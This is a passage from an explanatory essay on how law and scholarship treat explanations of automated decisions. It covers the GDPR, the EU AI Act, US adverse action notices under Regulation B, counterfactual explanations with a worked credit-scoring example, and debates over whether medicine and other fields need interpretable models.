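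Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay limited to those sections would not change its date. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A refused applicant could argue that she has had the right since August 2026, and a bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. For now, someone refused by a fully automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

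### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or tell applicants that they can request those reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices are meant to discourage discrimination and show applicants where they fall short.

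The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender may not simply tell an applicant that her score was too low. It must give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it may not leave out a principal reason. If it refused her because of the age of her car, it must say so, even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

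The comments are less strict about whether the applicant can use the reasons. They advise that giving more than four is unlikely to help her, but they do not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that she had not lived at her address long enough.

In a press release, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that the duty applies even to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders may not tick a reason on its sample form if it does not match the real one. It withdrew both pieces of guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

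Regulation B itself still applies and has no exception for complex models. The bureau changed other parts of it from 21 July 2026, but none of the main changes listed in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, affects the notices. The bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* still required accurate reasons in August 2026. So a lender that cannot tell which factors led to its model's refusals still seems unable to comply, although the bureau no longer has guidance that says so.

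The European and American rules all contain some version of both standards:

| | True of the decision | Usable by the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles that the company actually applied | Concise, easy to understand and sufficient for contesting the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |
| Regulation B | The principal factors that the lender actually considered or scored | Specific, and preferably no more than four reasons |

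A company may have several explanations that meet both standards, and it then has to choose between them.

### Two changes that would each reverse a refusal

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind. To find one, the company searches for altered data *x′* that make this sum as small as possible:

*λ* × (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered data, and *y′* is the output the person wanted. The company raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. The last term, *d*, measures the size of the change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people usually differ on it. This makes it possible to compare changes in inputs with different units, such as years and euros.

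The company has to run the model to find a counterfactual, but the applicant sees only the result. That result can be evidence of discrimination. If changing only an applicant's recorded race would reverse the decision, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Take an invented agency that scores people for phone contracts:

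score = 50 + 2 × years at present address − 5 × bills paid late in the past year

The phone company accepts anyone who scores 50 or more. A woman who has lived at her address for three years and paid two bills late scores 50 + 6 − 10 = 46. Two more years at the address would have raised her score to 50, and one fewer late bill would have raised it to 51, so either would have got her the contract.

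Suppose the median absolute deviation is 4 for years at an address and 1 for late bills. Two more years at her address is then a change of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and one fewer late bill is a change of 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The agency would report the smaller change, that she needed two more years at her address. But if one of her late bills is eight months old, it will drop out of the score in four months, so "one fewer late bill" is the better answer for someone who wants a phone soon.

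If she wants to contest the refusal, her argument depends on which answer she gets. If she is told about her address, she can object that people who move house may still pay their bills. If she is told about late bills, she can check the record for mistakes. An agency that wanted to avoid complaints could, without lying, report whichever reason she was less likely to dispute.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would solve the problem here. But in a model with ten inputs, somebody could change any one input or any of 45 pairs, so the agency would still have to choose which counterfactuals to give. It should choose according to the purpose of the explanation. Facts and rules that she could dispute suit the GDPR's emphasis on contesting decisions, while changes that she could make suit the American aim of showing people where they fall short.

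Regulation B leaves lenders a similar choice. Its official comments allow a lender to compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied. If the phone agency were an American lender, its averages might look like this:

| | Points for address | Points for late bills |
|---|---|---|
| The refused woman | 6 | −10 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 10 | −10 |
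| Average of all applicants | 8 | −2.5 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she is 4 points behind on her address and even with them on late bills, so the notice would name her address. Compared with all applicants, she is 2 points behind on her address and 7.5 behind on late bills, so the notice would list late bills first. Both methods are lawful and both calculations are correct, but they would give her different main reasons.

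### Whether medicine needs explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers are still unsure why it works. Good trials can show that a treatment helps even when nobody can explain how. London concludes that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get a model they can explain. He would limit each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

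A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more than twice as many patients died on two of them as on a placebo.

London's argument supports using opaque models that have passed a comparable trial. A high score on old hospital records is much weaker evidence, as the pneumonia case showed. A trial has to compare patients' outcomes when doctors use the model with outcomes when they do not.

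Even a good trial gives direct evidence only about the kinds of patients who took part. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of younger patients correctly but only 55% of older ones, and 95% of the patients in the trial are younger. The model would be right 93% of the time in the trial, but 75% of the time in a hospital where half of the patients are older.

Knowing a treatment's mechanism can help doctors see where a trial result might not apply. If they know that the kidneys remove a drug from the body, they have reason to be careful with patients whose kidneys are failing, even if the trial included none. A faithful explanation of a model could similarly show that the model relies on a sign of disease that looks different in older people. Testing the model on a hospital's own older patients would provide better evidence, so explanations are most valuable where such a test is impractical or nobody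 has thought of it.

Boris Babic and colleagues doubt that post hoc explanations can do this job. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), they warn that such explanations may not give the model's real reasons, may change a lot when a patient's data barely change, and can leave doctors with a false sense that they understand the model. The experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong answers support this warning. The warning does not apply in the same way to readable models, which they distinguish from opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Babic and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on evidence that a system is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate.

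### Whether other safeguards could replace explanations

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that treating it as the goal hides other solutions. An auditor can look for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing a model's errors across groups. A hospital can justify relying on a model by showing that it is reliable.

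This is convincing for many audits, but less so for a person who wants to contest a decision. A human could decide the case again instead of explaining the first decision, and the GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. But the applicant would still need to know what to tell the new decision-maker. If she does not know that late bills counted against her, she has no reason to bring proof that she paid on time. The Court of Justice gave much the same reason for holding that people must be able to understand a decision before they contest it.

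In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object that people demand more transparency from machines than from each other. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, even to those who make them. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed and was trying to achieve, and nobody expects her to describe her neurons. They want similar explanations of algorithms, rather than accounts of the algorithms' internal structure.

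They are right about the kind of explanation most people need, and the Court's refusal to accept a formula alone fits their view. The law has a double standard only in part. Regulation B treats people and machines alike, so if an employee refuses the loan, the reasons must relate to what the employee actually reviewed. But the GDPR right that CK used applies specifically to automated decisions.

There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a person. A model's owner can change one input and run it again, whereas a judge asked to decide the same case again will remember the first decision. One model may also decide millions of cases, so a mistake in it can affect far more people than an employee's mistake.

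London's comparison with drugs is weakest for decisions like the refusal of CK's contract. A patient on lithium and her doctor both want her to get better, and she can stop taking it if it does not help. A refused applicant has not agreed to anything, and the company's interests may conflict with hers. If 95% of a company's refusals are correct, that may justify its use of the model, but the applicant needs to know whether her refusal is one of the other 5%. CK could not have learned from any accuracy figure for the agency's model that the score the agency showed her did not match the one that led to her refusal.
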